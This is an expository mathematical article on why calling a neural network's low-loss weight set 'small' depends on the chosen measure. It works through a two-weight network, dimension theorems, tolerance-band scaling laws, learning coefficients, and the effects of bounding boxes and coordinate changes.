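# How the choice of measure decides whether a neural network's low-loss weights form a small set

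## What it means to call a training target small

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, that determine its output for any given input. The word "weights" commonly covers both. Training is the search for weights that make the network do well on a set of examples, the training data. If each weight has its own axis, every possible setting of the network is a single point in weight space, which has as many dimensions as the network has weights. This description applies equally to a toy network with two weights and a large language model with billions.

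The loss measures, at each point of weight space, how badly the network with those weights fits the training data. One common choice, the squared loss, adds up the squared differences between the network's output and the correct answer over all the examples. It equals zero exactly when the network gets every example right. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, starts from some point, usually a random one, computes the direction in which the loss falls most steeply there, moves the weights a short step in that direction, and repeats. As the step size goes to zero, the sequence of steps becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow. Gradient flow is an idealization, since real training takes steps of finite size, but it is much easier to analyse. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys what is known about it for networks that only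 multiply their inputs by weights.

Training aims for weight settings with low loss. The zero-loss set consists of all weight settings whose training loss is exactly zero. Few real training runs reach zero loss, so it is often more useful to pick a small number ε and consider the tolerance band, the set of all weight settings whose training loss is at most ε. "Low-loss set" refers to either set. The zero-loss set lies inside every tolerance band, and it can be empty. This happens, for example, when the data contain the same input twice with two different answers, because no network can match both.

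When we call the set of low-loss weights a small target, "small" must refer to some kind of size other than the number of points, because the set usually contains infinitely many. The description is natural if almost any random choice of weights gives a useless network and gradient descent still finds one that works.

### Why a set has no size until someone chooses a measure

Counting shows which of two finite sets is larger, but it is much less useful for comparing infinite sets. ThatsMaths' *The Size of Things* (2021) calls cardinality, the number of points in a set, a "blunt instrument" because two line segments of different lengths have the same cardinality, as do a line and a plane. A curve of zero-loss settings therefore has as many points as the plane around it.

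A finer tool is a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets. Heil's textbook chapter *Abstract Measure Theory* (2025) defines it formally. Sizes run from zero to infinity, the empty set has size zero, and the size of a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes, even for an infinite sequence of sets. Everyday quantities add in the same way. The University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* start with eggs (twelve and six make eighteen), then move to lengths, areas and masses. Some measures cannot assign a size to every set, but low-loss sets always have one if the loss varies continuously with the weights.

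Many different measures satisfy these rules. Lebesgue measure is ordinary length, area and volume, extended to any number of dimensions. Counting measure defines the size of a finite set as its number of elements and the size of an infinite set as infinity. Heil describes a measure that gives size 1 to every set containing one chosen point and size 0 to every other set. Any non-negative function on the space can also act as a density. The size of a set is then the integral of the density over that set, so regions of equal volume can have different sizes.

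These measures can give the same set completely different sizes. The plane without the one chosen point has infinite area, but it has size zero under the measure that counts only that point. This also happens with more ordinary measures. If we cut the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.1, the left piece has length 0.1 and the right piece has length 0.9. Under a measure with density 9 on the left piece and 1/9 on the right, the left piece has size 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the right piece has size 0.9/9 = 0.1, so the same two pieces have swapped sizes.

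A null set is a set to which a given measure assigns size zero. It can still contain infinitely many points, as a circle does even though the curve has no area. Whether a set is null depends on the measure as well as the set, since a single point has size zero under Lebesgue measure and size 1 under counting measure. "Almost every" means "all except a null set", so it also depends on the measure, which is usually Lebesgue measure even when unstated. Heil uses Lebesgue measure by default on ordinary space, as most textbooks do, but this is a notational convention and doesn't show that Lebesgue measure is the right one for the weights of a neural network. Anyone who calls a training target small is relying on a reference measure, the measure used to judge the target's size, even if they don't name it.

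### Two definitions of optimization that depend on size

The question matters outside pure mathematics because two well-known accounts of optimization depend on it. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. The target set has to be "small relative to the basin of attraction". In dynamical systems theory, the target is an attractor.

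Some of Flint's cases depend on the size condition. A capped bottle keeps its water inside, but it is not an optimizing system, in part because the target is no smaller than the basin (both are water inside the bottle). Flint also excludes the universe as a whole, which drifts towards maximum disorder, or admits it only as an extremely weak case, because nearly all configurations are disordered. Flint argues this from what one would find by sampling a configuration at random, which presupposes a measure without naming it. In another example, a short program finds the square root of two by gradient descent. The starting points are the numbers the computer can represent and the target is just one of them, so counting would be enough to compare their sizes.

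For a computer running gradient descent, Flint takes the configurations to be those of the atoms in the machine, and warns against analysing only the space the program searches. Weight space is such a space, so applying the definition there is a simplification. The problem of size arises in both spaces, because each requires comparing the target with the basin.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, puts a number on the smallness of the target. The calculation starts from a preference ordering over outcomes and "a measure of the space of outcomes". Take the outcome that a process achieved, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide the measure of that collection by the measure of the whole space. If the resulting fraction is p, the optimization power is −log₂ p bits. An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits, and every further halving of the fraction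 adds one bit. Training fits this scheme easily if lower loss ranks higher. When a run ends at loss ε, the outcomes at least as good form the tolerance band at ε, and the score is

−log₂ (measure of the band / measure of weight space).

Yudkowsky makes the measure an explicit part of the definition, whereas Flint leaves it implicit. Yudkowsky suggests that one could count outcomes when they form a finite, discrete list, and elsewhere in the essay describes the measure as a prior that gives the probabilities of outcomes without optimization. Neither specifies a measure for weight space, so two people could apply the same definition to the same training run and reach different conclusions.

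### A network with two weights

The smallest useful test case is a network with one input, one output and two weights, a and b. It multiplies the input x by one weight and the result by the other, so that f(x) = abx. The training data consist of a single example: for the input x = 1 the correct output is y = 1. The squared loss is then

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

Weight space is the plane with coordinates a and b, and the zero-loss set is the hyperbola ab = 1. Both weights are positive on one branch and negative on the other. Both branches extend to infinity, so points as far out as (100, 0.01) and (0.001, 1000) have zero loss. All these solutions compute the same function, f(x) = x, because the output depends only on the product of the weights.

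The tolerance band at ε contains the points where (ab − 1)² ≤ ε, so ab lies within √ε of 1. For ε = 0.01, that means 0.9 ≤ ab ≤ 1.1. The band lies on both sides of the hyperbola and narrows further out. At a = 1, b ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, while at a = 10 it ranges only from 0.09 to 0.11.

Theorists often use this example because it shares several features with larger networks and can be drawn. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, point out that its loss has a continuum of minima and that multiplying one weight by any non-zero number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged. They also show that any data set, however large, gives this network a loss of the form (ab − Φ)², up to a constant factor and an added constant, where Φ is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. If no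 such line passes through all the examples, the added constant is positive and the zero-loss set is empty, but for non-zero Φ the points of lowest loss still form a hyperbola.

Which starting points does training carry to the hyperbola? Under gradient flow, each weight moves at a speed equal to the downward slope of the loss in its direction:

da/dt = 2b(1 − ab), db/dt = 2a(1 − ab).

These equations imply that a² − b² stays constant, because the contributions of the two weights cancel. They also imply that the gap between the current product and its goal, 1 − ab, changes at the rate −2(a² + b²)(1 − ab). The gap therefore shrinks exponentially as long as a² + b² stays above some fixed positive number.

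If a² and b² differ at the start, this condition holds because the difference between a² and b² stays constant and a² + b² can never fall below it. The flow then reaches the hyperbola in the limit. If a = b and neither is zero, the weights stay equal and move along the diagonal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The exception is the line a = −b, where the equations reduce to da/dt = −2a(1 + a²) and both weights shrink to zero. At the origin the slope of the loss is zero and the flow stops, although the loss is still 1. The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls in the direction a = b and rises in the direction a = −b. Beneventano and Woodworth prove the same result for networks of this kind with any number of hidden units, using a loss with a factor of ½ that changes the speed of the flow but not its path.

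The basin of attraction of the hyperbola is therefore the whole plane except one straight line, and that line is a null set under Lebesgue measure. Disturbances do no harm either. Push the weights to any other point off the line in the middle of training, and the flow heads back to the hyperbola, though perhaps to a different place on it. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) makes the point that the conserved quantity is enough to determine where the flow ends when both weights start out positive. Wendin and Altafini give the formula. With c = a² − b², the end point satisfies

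a² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)), b = 1/a,

and the sign of a + b at the start decides between the two branches. A start at (1, −0.9) ends near (1.05, 0.95). A start at (0.9, −1), just across the line a = −b, ends near (−0.95, −1.05).

The size of the basin depends on what counts as the target. Only starts on a single curve lead to any given point of the hyperbola, so that point's basin has zero area. The basin covers almost the whole plane only when the target is the entire zero-loss set.

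Finite steps shrink the basin to a bounded region. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) works out exactly which starts converge for a fixed step size, apart from a null set of exceptions. For the loss (ab − 1)² with a step size of 0.05, its formula gives an ellipse around the origin that extends a little over 6 units in every direction. Starts outside the ellipse overshoot and never settle on the hyperbola. Flint's square-root program has the same limitation. With its step size of 0.001, an initial guess of 100 jumps to about −3,900, and later guesses diverge. The ellipse grows without limit as the step size goes to zero, so gradient flow is a fair guide to the basin for small steps, but it is a less reliable guide to the end point. Beneventano and Woodworth show that finite steps, if they are not too large, gradually reduce the difference between a² and b²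 that the flow conserves, which makes the final weights more balanced.

Flint compares the target with the basin and Yudkowsky compares it with the entire space, but the difference hardly matters here because the basin under gradient flow is nearly the whole of weight space. Both definitions still need a measure, and there are four main families to choose from. Ordinary volume (Lebesgue measure on weight space) treats regions of equal volume as equally large wherever they lie. The initialization distribution, from which a network's weights are drawn before training, measures a region by the probability that training starts inside it. A count of storable settings measures a region by how many of its points a computer can represent at a given numerical precision. Measures on functions apply to sets of input–output behaviours instead of sets of weights, for example by drawing random weights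 and recording how often each function results.

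## Exact zero loss and near-zero loss

Under any measure, the size of the low-loss set also depends on whether it includes only weights with exactly zero loss or all weights with loss within some tolerance of zero. Under ordinary volume and the usual initialization distributions, the zero-loss set of a network trained with squared loss usually has size zero. If that set is non-empty, the set of weights within any positive tolerance has positive size, although that size can be so small that the difference hardly matters.

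### Each training example removes one dimension

Zero squared loss means a perfect fit, so each training example labelled with a single number imposes one equation on the weights. If a network has n weights and d such examples, with n larger than d, we would expect the solutions to form a set of dimension n − d. Cooper (2018) proved a theorem to this effect in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. It assumes squared loss, distinct inputs and a network whose output is a smooth (infinitely differentiable) function of its weights. Smoothness depends mainly on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Under these assumptions, the zero-loss set is generically either empty or a smooth surface of dimension n − d, where "surface" includes curves and higher-dimensional counterparts. The set's codimension, the number of dimensions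 it has fewer than weight space, is d.

The proof is short. For example i, let fᵢ(w) be the network's output at weights w minus the correct answer. Collect these errors into one map,

H(w) = (f₁(w), …, f_d(w)),

which takes a point of n-dimensional weight space to a point of d-dimensional space. The squared loss is the squared length of H(w), so the zero-loss set consists of the points that H takes to the origin. A point r is a regular value of H if the gradients of the d errors are linearly independent wherever H(w) = r, which means that none of them is a combination of the others. Each equation then cuts out a surface with one dimension fewer than weight space, the d surfaces cross cleanly, and the implicit function theorem makes their intersection a smooth surface of codimension d.

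If the origin is a regular value, nothing more is needed. If it isn't, Cooper uses Sard's theorem, which says that the values that are not regular form a null set. There are therefore regular values arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding one of them, r, to the labels gives new errors fᵢ − rᵢ, which have the origin as a regular value. In Cooper's theorem, "generically" means that the labels may first need an arbitrarily small change. Sard's theorem supports a stronger reading, in which the exceptional choices of labels form a null set in the space of all possible labels, so even the word "generically" relies on a reference measure.

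In the two-weight example, H(a, b) = ab − 1. Its gradient is (b, a), which vanishes only at the origin, where H equals −1. Zero is therefore a regular value, and the hyperbola ab = 1 has the expected dimension, 2 − 1 = 1. For a general label y, the map is ab − y, and zero is a regular value unless y = 0. When y = 0, the zero-loss set consists of the two coordinate axes, which do not form a smooth curve where they cross. Any change to the label, however small, replaces the axes with a hyperbola.

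Adding a third weight shows why the theorem needs both of its qualifications. Let f(x) = abcx and train on two examples, x = 1 and x = 2. With n = 3 weights and d = 2 examples, the expected dimension is n − d = 1, a curve. But the output at 2 is always twice the output at 1, so if the labels are 1 and 3, the zero-loss set is empty. If the labels are 1 and 2, the zero-loss set is the whole surface abc = 1, which has dimension 2. These labels are not generic, since almost any change to them makes the set empty.

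Cooper shows that wide networks have weights with exactly zero loss. Suppose the last layer before the output has at least d units, where d is the number of training inputs, and its activation function is smooth, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. For any labels, some setting of the weights then fits them exactly. To construct one, Cooper projects the training inputs onto a line, numbers them in order along it, and sets unit j's threshold between inputs j − 1 and j. Unit j is then nonzero only for input j and later ones, so Cooper can solve for the output weights one at a time.

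When each label is a list of ℓ numbers, each example imposes ℓ equations, so the codimension of the zero-loss set becomes ℓd. By this count, a network with ten outputs trained on 50,000 images needs more than 500,000 weights for that set to have positive dimension.

Labels in practice need not be generic, because they may follow a pattern that the network could represent with fewer units than it has. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) studies labels that come from a smaller network of the same type. In one of its examples, a network has two exponential units and six weights, while a single unit generates the labels. The weight settings that reproduce this unit exactly form a line and two planes. On the line, both units have the target unit's input weights, and their output weights add up to its output weight. On each plane,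 one unit matches the target unit and the other has an output weight of zero, which leaves its two input weights free. With five examples, Cooper's count gives a curve (6 − 5 = 1), but the zero-loss set contains the two planes however many examples there are.

### A set can be null and high-dimensional

A surface of codimension one or more has zero volume. If we only need to show that the zero-loss set has zero volume, a simpler result also covers non-generic labels. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a short proof that the zero set of a real-analytic function on a connected region has zero volume, unless the function is zero everywhere. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and the common activation function tanh are real-analytic, and so is the squared loss of a network built from them.

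If the function is zero at a point but its gradient is not, the zero set near that point is a surface of dimension n − 1, which has no volume. If the gradient is also zero, some higher derivative must be non-zero, because an analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at a point is zero everywhere. Some partial derivative one order below the first non-zero derivative is then zero at the point but has a non-zero gradient, so the point lies on a surface of that partial derivative's zeros, also of dimension n − 1. A function has only countably many partial derivatives, and a countable union of null sets is null, so the whole zero set has no volume. An appendix to *The probability of entanglement* (2007) reaches the same conclusion by slicing space into parallel lines. If the lines run in a suitable direction, the function has only isolated zeros on each one, which have no length, so the zero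 set has no volume.

The cross ab = 0 and the line and planes of Luo and colleagues therefore have measure zero, even though neither set is a smooth surface of the predicted dimension. An analytic loss is zero everywhere only in degenerate cases, such as when the two-weight network is trained on the single example x = 0, y = 0.

A set has zero probability under a Gaussian distribution exactly when it has zero volume (Lebesgue measure). The integral of any density over a set with no volume is zero, and a Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so its integral over a set of positive volume is positive. *A structure theorem for multiple correlation sequences on nilsystems* (2026) uses the same step on curved spaces, extending the result on analytic functions to a measure whose density is smooth and strictly positive in local coordinates. If a network's squared loss is analytic and not identically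 zero, a Gaussian initialization has probability zero of landing on a perfect fit. A uniform distribution on a box has the same null sets as Lebesgue measure inside the box, but it also gives measure zero to everything outside.

A null set can still have high dimension. If a network with a million weights is trained on 1,000 generic examples that it can fit, its zero-loss set has dimension 999,000. At any solution, the weights can start to move in 999,000 independent directions along the set, and only 1,000 independent directions lead away from it. Even one direction leading away would be enough to make the set's volume zero. Neither zero volume nor high dimension implies that the set is hard to reach.

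Dimension can also distinguish between sets that have the same volume. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) compares the zero-loss set with the "star locus", a family of points where the gradient of the loss is zero but the loss need not be. For a network with ℓ layers of weights and m units in each hidden layer, the leading term in the dimension is (ℓ − 2)m² for the zero-loss set and (ℓ − 3)m² for the star locus. Both sets have zero volume, but in wide networks the zero-loss set has roughly m² more dimensions.

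### When perfect scores fill a region

The argument for analytic functions fails when the activation function is flat over a whole interval. The best-known example is the ReLU, max(0, z). With a ReLU, the two-weight network becomes f(x) = b·max(0, ax). At the training input x = 1, the output is 0 for every b whenever a is negative. If the label is y = 0, half the plane therefore has zero loss. Changing the label to y = 1 raises the loss on that half-plane to 1, and the zero-loss set is then a single branch of the hyperbola.

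Larger networks have such plateaus too, because a unit whose input is well below zero stays inactive when the weights change slightly. In the experiments in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 2* (2020), a bias of −20 left every hidden unit inactive on every example. With labels of 1 and −1, the loss stayed at 1 when the weight vectors changed. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) traces some poor local minima to the same mechanism, since a network with inactive units can fail to respond to some of its data at all. If all the labels were zero and the network had no output bias, the plateau would be a zero-loss region of positive volume.

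This can also happen with a smooth activation function, so the ReLU's sharp corner is not the cause. Cooper suggests, for example, the function that equals x·exp(−1/x) for positive x and 0 otherwise. It is smooth everywhere but not analytic at 0, and it is flat on the same half of the line as the ReLU. Cooper's theorem still holds for this function because all-zero labels are not generic.

With more ordinary labels, the zero-loss set of a ReLU network can have the same codimension as that of a smooth network. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) examines networks with a one-dimensional input and one hidden layer. It divides weight space into activation regions, within which the same units are active on the same examples. If the network is somewhat larger than the data require, then in all but a small fraction of the non-empty regions, the hidden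 weights and biases that minimize the loss reach zero loss and form a flat set whose codimension is the number of examples. The set is flat because the output is linear in the hidden weights and biases when the output weights and the pattern of active units are fixed.

The choice of loss matters at least as much as the activation function. We can return to f(x) = abx and treat x = 1 as a classification example whose correct class is "positive".

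| Loss | Value at (a, b) | Zero-loss set | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, label 1 | (ab − 1)² | the hyperbola ab = 1 | zero |
| Classification error | 0 if ab > 0, otherwise 1 | two quadrants | half of any box centred on the origin |
| Hinge loss | max(0, 1 − ab) | ab ≥ 1 | infinite |
| Cross-entropy | ln(1 + e^(−ab)) | empty | zero |

Classification error counts only wrong answers, so it doesn't depend on the exact size of the output. The hinge loss also penalizes correct answers until their margin is large enough. For both, zero loss requires the outputs to satisfy inequalities rather than equations, and the weights that satisfy inequalities usually form a region of positive volume.

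Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct answer. In the table it approaches zero as ab grows but never reaches it. Its tolerance bands still have positive size, but they move outwards as ε falls, because a loss of at most ε requires ab to be at least about ln(1/ε) when ε is small. For a network trained this way, the set of weights with zero loss is empty, so a claim about the size of the target has to specify a tolerance or use a different criterion, such as perfect accuracy.

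### How fast a tolerance band shrinks

Suppose the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of codimension k, as in Cooper's theorem with k = d. Near the surface the k errors have independent gradients, so the errors themselves can serve as k of the n coordinates of weight space. The other n − k coordinates run along the surface. In these coordinates the loss is f₁² + … + f_k², and a loss of at most ε means that the errors lie in a k-dimensional ball of radius √ε. The volume of a k-dimensional ball is proportional to the k-th power of its radius. Within any bounded region, the volume of the band is therefore

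V(ε) ≈ c ε^(k/2)

for small ε. The constant c combines the volume of a ball of radius 1, the extent of the surface inside the region and the distortion due to the change of coordinates.

In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) proves a version of this law for networks whose activation functions are powers and whose loss is the squared distance to a target polynomial. The proof straightens the coordinates in the same way, then integrates in polar coordinates.

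For the hyperbola k is 1, so the area of the band should shrink like √ε. At a given a, the band is about 2√ε/|a| wide in the b direction. Adding this up over both branches inside the box where a and b run from −R to R gives approximately 8√ε ln R. With R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the band covers 1.84 of the box's 400 units of area, and with ε = 0.0001 it covers 0.184. (Over the whole plane the area is infinite for every positive ε, which is why the calculation needs a box.)

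When the codimension k is high, the volume shrinks drastically as ε decreases. With k = 1,000, cutting ε by a factor of 100 cuts the volume by a factor of 100^500, or 10^1000. The band has positive volume at every tolerance, but at small tolerances the volume is so tiny that the distinction between "positive" and "null" makes little practical difference. On Yudkowsky's scale of optimization power, each halving of ε adds k/2 bits, or 500 here.

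The exponent is more robust than the constant c, which depends on the units in which we state the loss. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10^(−885), so the target seems extremely small even at ε = 1. If we average the squared errors over the 1,000 examples instead of adding them up, c grows by a factor of 10^1500 and the target seems extremely large, although the network has not changed.

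A smooth zero-loss set does not guarantee the exponent k/2. The loss must also rise quadratically in every direction away from the set, which it does in Cooper's setting because the gradients are independent. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives an example of a statistical model with three parameters whose zero-loss set is a straight line near the point being studied. The codimension k is 2, so the rule would give an exponent of 1. But the loss behaves like u² + v⁴, up to constant factors, where u and v measure displacement from the line in two directions. When the loss is at most ε, u can be about as large as ε^(1/2) and v about as large as ε^(1/4), so the volume shrinks like their product, ε^(3/4). The exponent is therefore 3/4, and half the codimension is only an upper bound on it.

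### The general law and the learning coefficient

One formula covers all these cases. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state it for any non-negative analytic function on a bounded parameter space. Applied to a loss whose minimum is zero, it gives

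V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero, where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. It is always a positive rational number, and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, is at least 1. Watanabe's theory usually applies the formula to the expected loss on the distribution that generates the data, but the mathematics works equally well for an analytic training loss.

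Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, explains where λ and m come from. By a theorem of Hironaka, one can always find new coordinates u₁, …, uₙ in which the loss is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2p₁)···uₙ^(2pₙ). The change of coordinates distorts volume, and up to a positive factor the distortion is also a product of powers, |u₁^(q₁)···uₙ^(qₙ)|. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of

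(qⱼ + 1)/(2pⱼ)

over all the coordinates and all the local patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain this minimum. A few flat directions therefore determine the volume of the whole band when ε is small.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples that show how much λ can vary in the same number of dimensions. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss area near the origin shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, it shrinks like ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 divides the first area by 10,000 and the second by only 10. A lower coefficient therefore means more volume at any given small tolerance (*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, 2024). Lau and colleagues also interpret λ, when m = 1, as the number of additional bits needed to locate the band each time the tolerance halves,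 which connects λ to description length.

In classical statistics, the best setting is a single point, the loss grows quadratically in every direction near it, and λ is n/2. Watanabe calls a model singular when these conditions don't hold. The two-weight example is singular in this sense even with the label 1. Although the hyperbola is smooth, the loss is flat along it, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

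### What a crossing adds

Changing the label to 0 gives a target with a genuine crossing. The loss becomes (ab)², and the tolerance band is the region where |ab| ≤ δ, with δ = √ε. Take the box where a and b run from −R to R, with δ smaller than R², and look at the quarter of it where both weights are positive. For a below δ/R, every b up to R qualifies, which contributes an area of δ. For larger a, b can go up to δ/a, and integrating this from δ/R to R contributes δ ln(R²/δ). The four quarters together have area

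4δ(1 + ln(R²/δ)).

Substituting √ε for δ gives a leading term of 2√ε ln(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The exponent is the same as for the hyperbola, but the crossing adds a logarithmic factor. The table compares the two labels for R = 10, where the box has area 400.

| ε | Area of the band, label 1 | Area of the band, label 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.84 | 3.16 | 1.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.184 | 0.408 | 2.2 |
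| 0.00000001 | 0.00184 | 0.00593 | 3.2 |

The ratio grows without limit, but very slowly. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves a general rule that explains the logarithm. When a function is a product of two factors in separate variables, its exponent is the smaller of the factors' exponents, and if those exponents are equal, the multiplicities add. Here the factors a² and b² both have exponent 1/2 and multiplicity 1, so the product has exponent 1/2 and multiplicity 2.

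The exponent also changes in a closely related network. Graziani considers two weights and an activation function that raises its input to the power r, where r is at least 2, so the output is ba^r x^r. For any non-zero target, λ is 1/2, as it was for the hyperbola. For the target 0, it drops to 1/(2r), because the output barely changes with a when a is close to zero. With r = 2, cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 divides the area by 100 if the target is non-zero, but only by 10 if it is zero. When the target is zero, both axes still have zero loss, but as ε falls, nearly all of the band's area lies along the line a = 0, where the loss is flattest. Different parts of a null zero-loss set can therefore have very different amounts of low-loss volume around them.

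### Changing the density changes only the constant

All these volumes use Lebesgue measure. Now suppose that we measure the band with a probability density p, and that within the bounded region p stays between two positive constants, c₁ ≤ p ≤ c₂. The probability P(ε) of the band then satisfies

c₁V(ε) ≤ P(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

Multiplying V by a constant doesn't change the power of ε or of the logarithm. If p is also smooth, P(ε) follows the same law as V(ε), with the same λ and m but a different c. Lin proves this for every smooth positive density on a bounded region of the usual kind, and Graziani notes that Gaussian and uniform distributions qualify. Lau and colleagues use the same pair of inequalities to show that λ and m don't change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

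Under a uniform distribution on the box with R = 10, the band around the hyperbola has a probability of about 0.046√ε. If a and b are instead independent standard Gaussians, the probability is about 0.27√ε, nearly six times as large. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 divides both probabilities by 10.

The agreement fails if the density vanishes on the zero-loss set. Suppose the label is 0 and the density is proportional to |ab|, which is zero on both axes. The density in the band is then at most a constant times √ε, so the band's probability shrinks faster than its area as ε shrinks, and λ rises from 1/2 to 1. A density proportional to a² + b² vanishes only where the axes cross. It leaves λ at 1/2 but removes the logarithm, because the logarithm came from the region near the crossing, where this density is small. Statisticians use densities that vanish in this way. Jeffreys' prior is zero at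 singularities, and Watanabe notes that with this prior the learning coefficient of a singular model is at least n/2. A density that becomes infinite on the set can lower λ.

A uniform distribution drops to zero outside its region, and this sharp edge can also affect the exponent. In Lin's example, the function xy² near the origin has exponent 1/2 on the wedge where 0 ≤ y ≤ x but 2/3 on the wedge where 0 ≤ x ≤ y, because the second wedge touches the flattest part of the zero set only at the origin. Rescaling a network's weights can carry its exact solutions out to infinity, as it does along the hyperbola, so these solutions often meet the edge of any bounded region one chooses.

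Even when changing the measure leaves the exponent λ the same, it can change the constant by a huge factor. For 1,000 independent standard Gaussian weights, the density at a typical draw is about 10^217 times smaller than at the origin. Two regions with the same λ can therefore differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a region with a larger λ can remain more probable until ε is extremely small.

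The law can also be inaccurate for the area itself at an ordinary tolerance. If the two-weight network has the label 0.01, the zero-loss set is again a hyperbola, so m = 1, and the limiting formula for R = 10 is 4√ε ln(100/0.01), which gives an area of 3.68 at ε = 0.01. The true area is 3.16, the same to two decimal places as for the label 0, where m = 2. At this tolerance the band is much wider than the gap between the hyperbola and the axes, so it looks like a band around the cross. The formula becomes accurate only when √ε is well below 0.01. The tiny change of label that restores Cooper's smooth surface therefore changes m at once, but it hardly affects the size of the band when √ε is much larger than the change.

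## Ordinary volume in weight space

The areas in the previous section are Lebesgue measures, which people usually have in mind when they call a low-loss set large or small. Lebesgue measure looks neutral because a region keeps its volume when we move it elsewhere in weight space. Apart from the choice of unit, it is the only measure that has this property and gives every box a finite, positive volume. We can use it without knowing how training starts or what the data look like. But whether a low-loss set counts as small can still depend on how much of weight space we consider and which coordinates we use.

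### A fraction needs a box

Yudkowsky's score divides the measure of the tolerance band by the measure of the whole space. Under Lebesgue measure, weight space has infinite volume, so a band with finite volume fills a fraction of zero, however wide it is. A band with infinite volume gives infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. This problem is usually avoided by considering only a box in which every weight lies between −R and R.

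The two-weight example shows how much the box matters. To find the band's area at ε = 0.01, we can reuse the earlier formula for one quarter of the box, δ(1 + ln(R²/δ)). We subtract its value at δ = 0.9 from its value at δ = 1.1 and double the result to include the negative branch, which gives about 0.8 ln R. (When R = 1, the box cuts off most of the band and leaves only two small corners.)

| R | Area of the box | Area of the band inside it | Fraction | Yudkowsky's score in bits |
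|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.555 | 3.5% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 400 | 1.84 | 0.46% | 7.8 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 3.68 | 0.009% | 13.4 |

The band has infinite total area, but its area inside the box grows only logarithmically with R, while the area of the box grows like R². The fraction of the box that the band fills therefore tends to zero as R grows. This fraction is zero for R below 0.95 and peaks at about 3.7% when R is near 1.65. No value of R is an obvious choice for measuring it.

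With the hinge loss, the zero-loss set is the region ab ≥ 1. This set also has infinite volume, but it fills 20% of the box with R = 2, 47% with R = 10 and nearly half of any much larger box. A target's infinite volume therefore doesn't determine its share of the space.

The choice of box matters far more in high dimensions. In a network with a million weights, doubling R multiplies the box's volume by 2^1,000,000. If the target fits inside the smaller box, its score rises by a million bits, although neither the network nor the training run has changed.

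Infinite volumes also occur in networks with more than two weights. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, show this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, at any minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero. Scaling one layer up and the other down can leave the output unchanged, so the connected region around the minimum where the loss rises by less than ε has infinite volume for every positive ε. Volume therefore cannot rank these minima. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found a simpler cause in a set of handwritten digits. Several pixels are zero in every validation image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the network's behaviour on those images.

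### Changing coordinates changes relative volumes

Suppose we describe the two-weight network by p = a³ instead of a, keeping to positive weights. The output is now p^(1/3)·bx, and the network can compute the same functions. Take two pieces of the band at ε = 0.01, one where a runs from 1 to 2 and one where it runs from 2 to 4. At each a, the band is 0.2/a wide in the b direction, so each piece has an area of 0.2 ln 2, or about 0.139, in the coordinates a and b. In the coordinates p and b, the areas are 0.9 and 3.6. In the coordinates ln a and b, they are 0.1 and 0.05. The second piece can therefore be as large as the first, four times as large or half as large, depending on which coordinates we use for the same network.

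A smooth change of coordinates multiplies the volume of a tiny region by the absolute value of the change's Jacobian determinant, which is the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones. For a linear change, this factor is the same everywhere. For example, measuring a in tenths makes both pieces ten times as large and leaves their ratio at 1. A nonlinear change usually stretches some regions more than others, which changes the ratios between their volumes.

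Even with a linear change, we have to transform the box along with the band to keep the percentage the same. If we measure a in tenths, the box with R = 10 becomes a rectangle of 200 by 20, and the band still fills 0.46% of it. If we instead draw a new square box in the new units, we get a different percentage.

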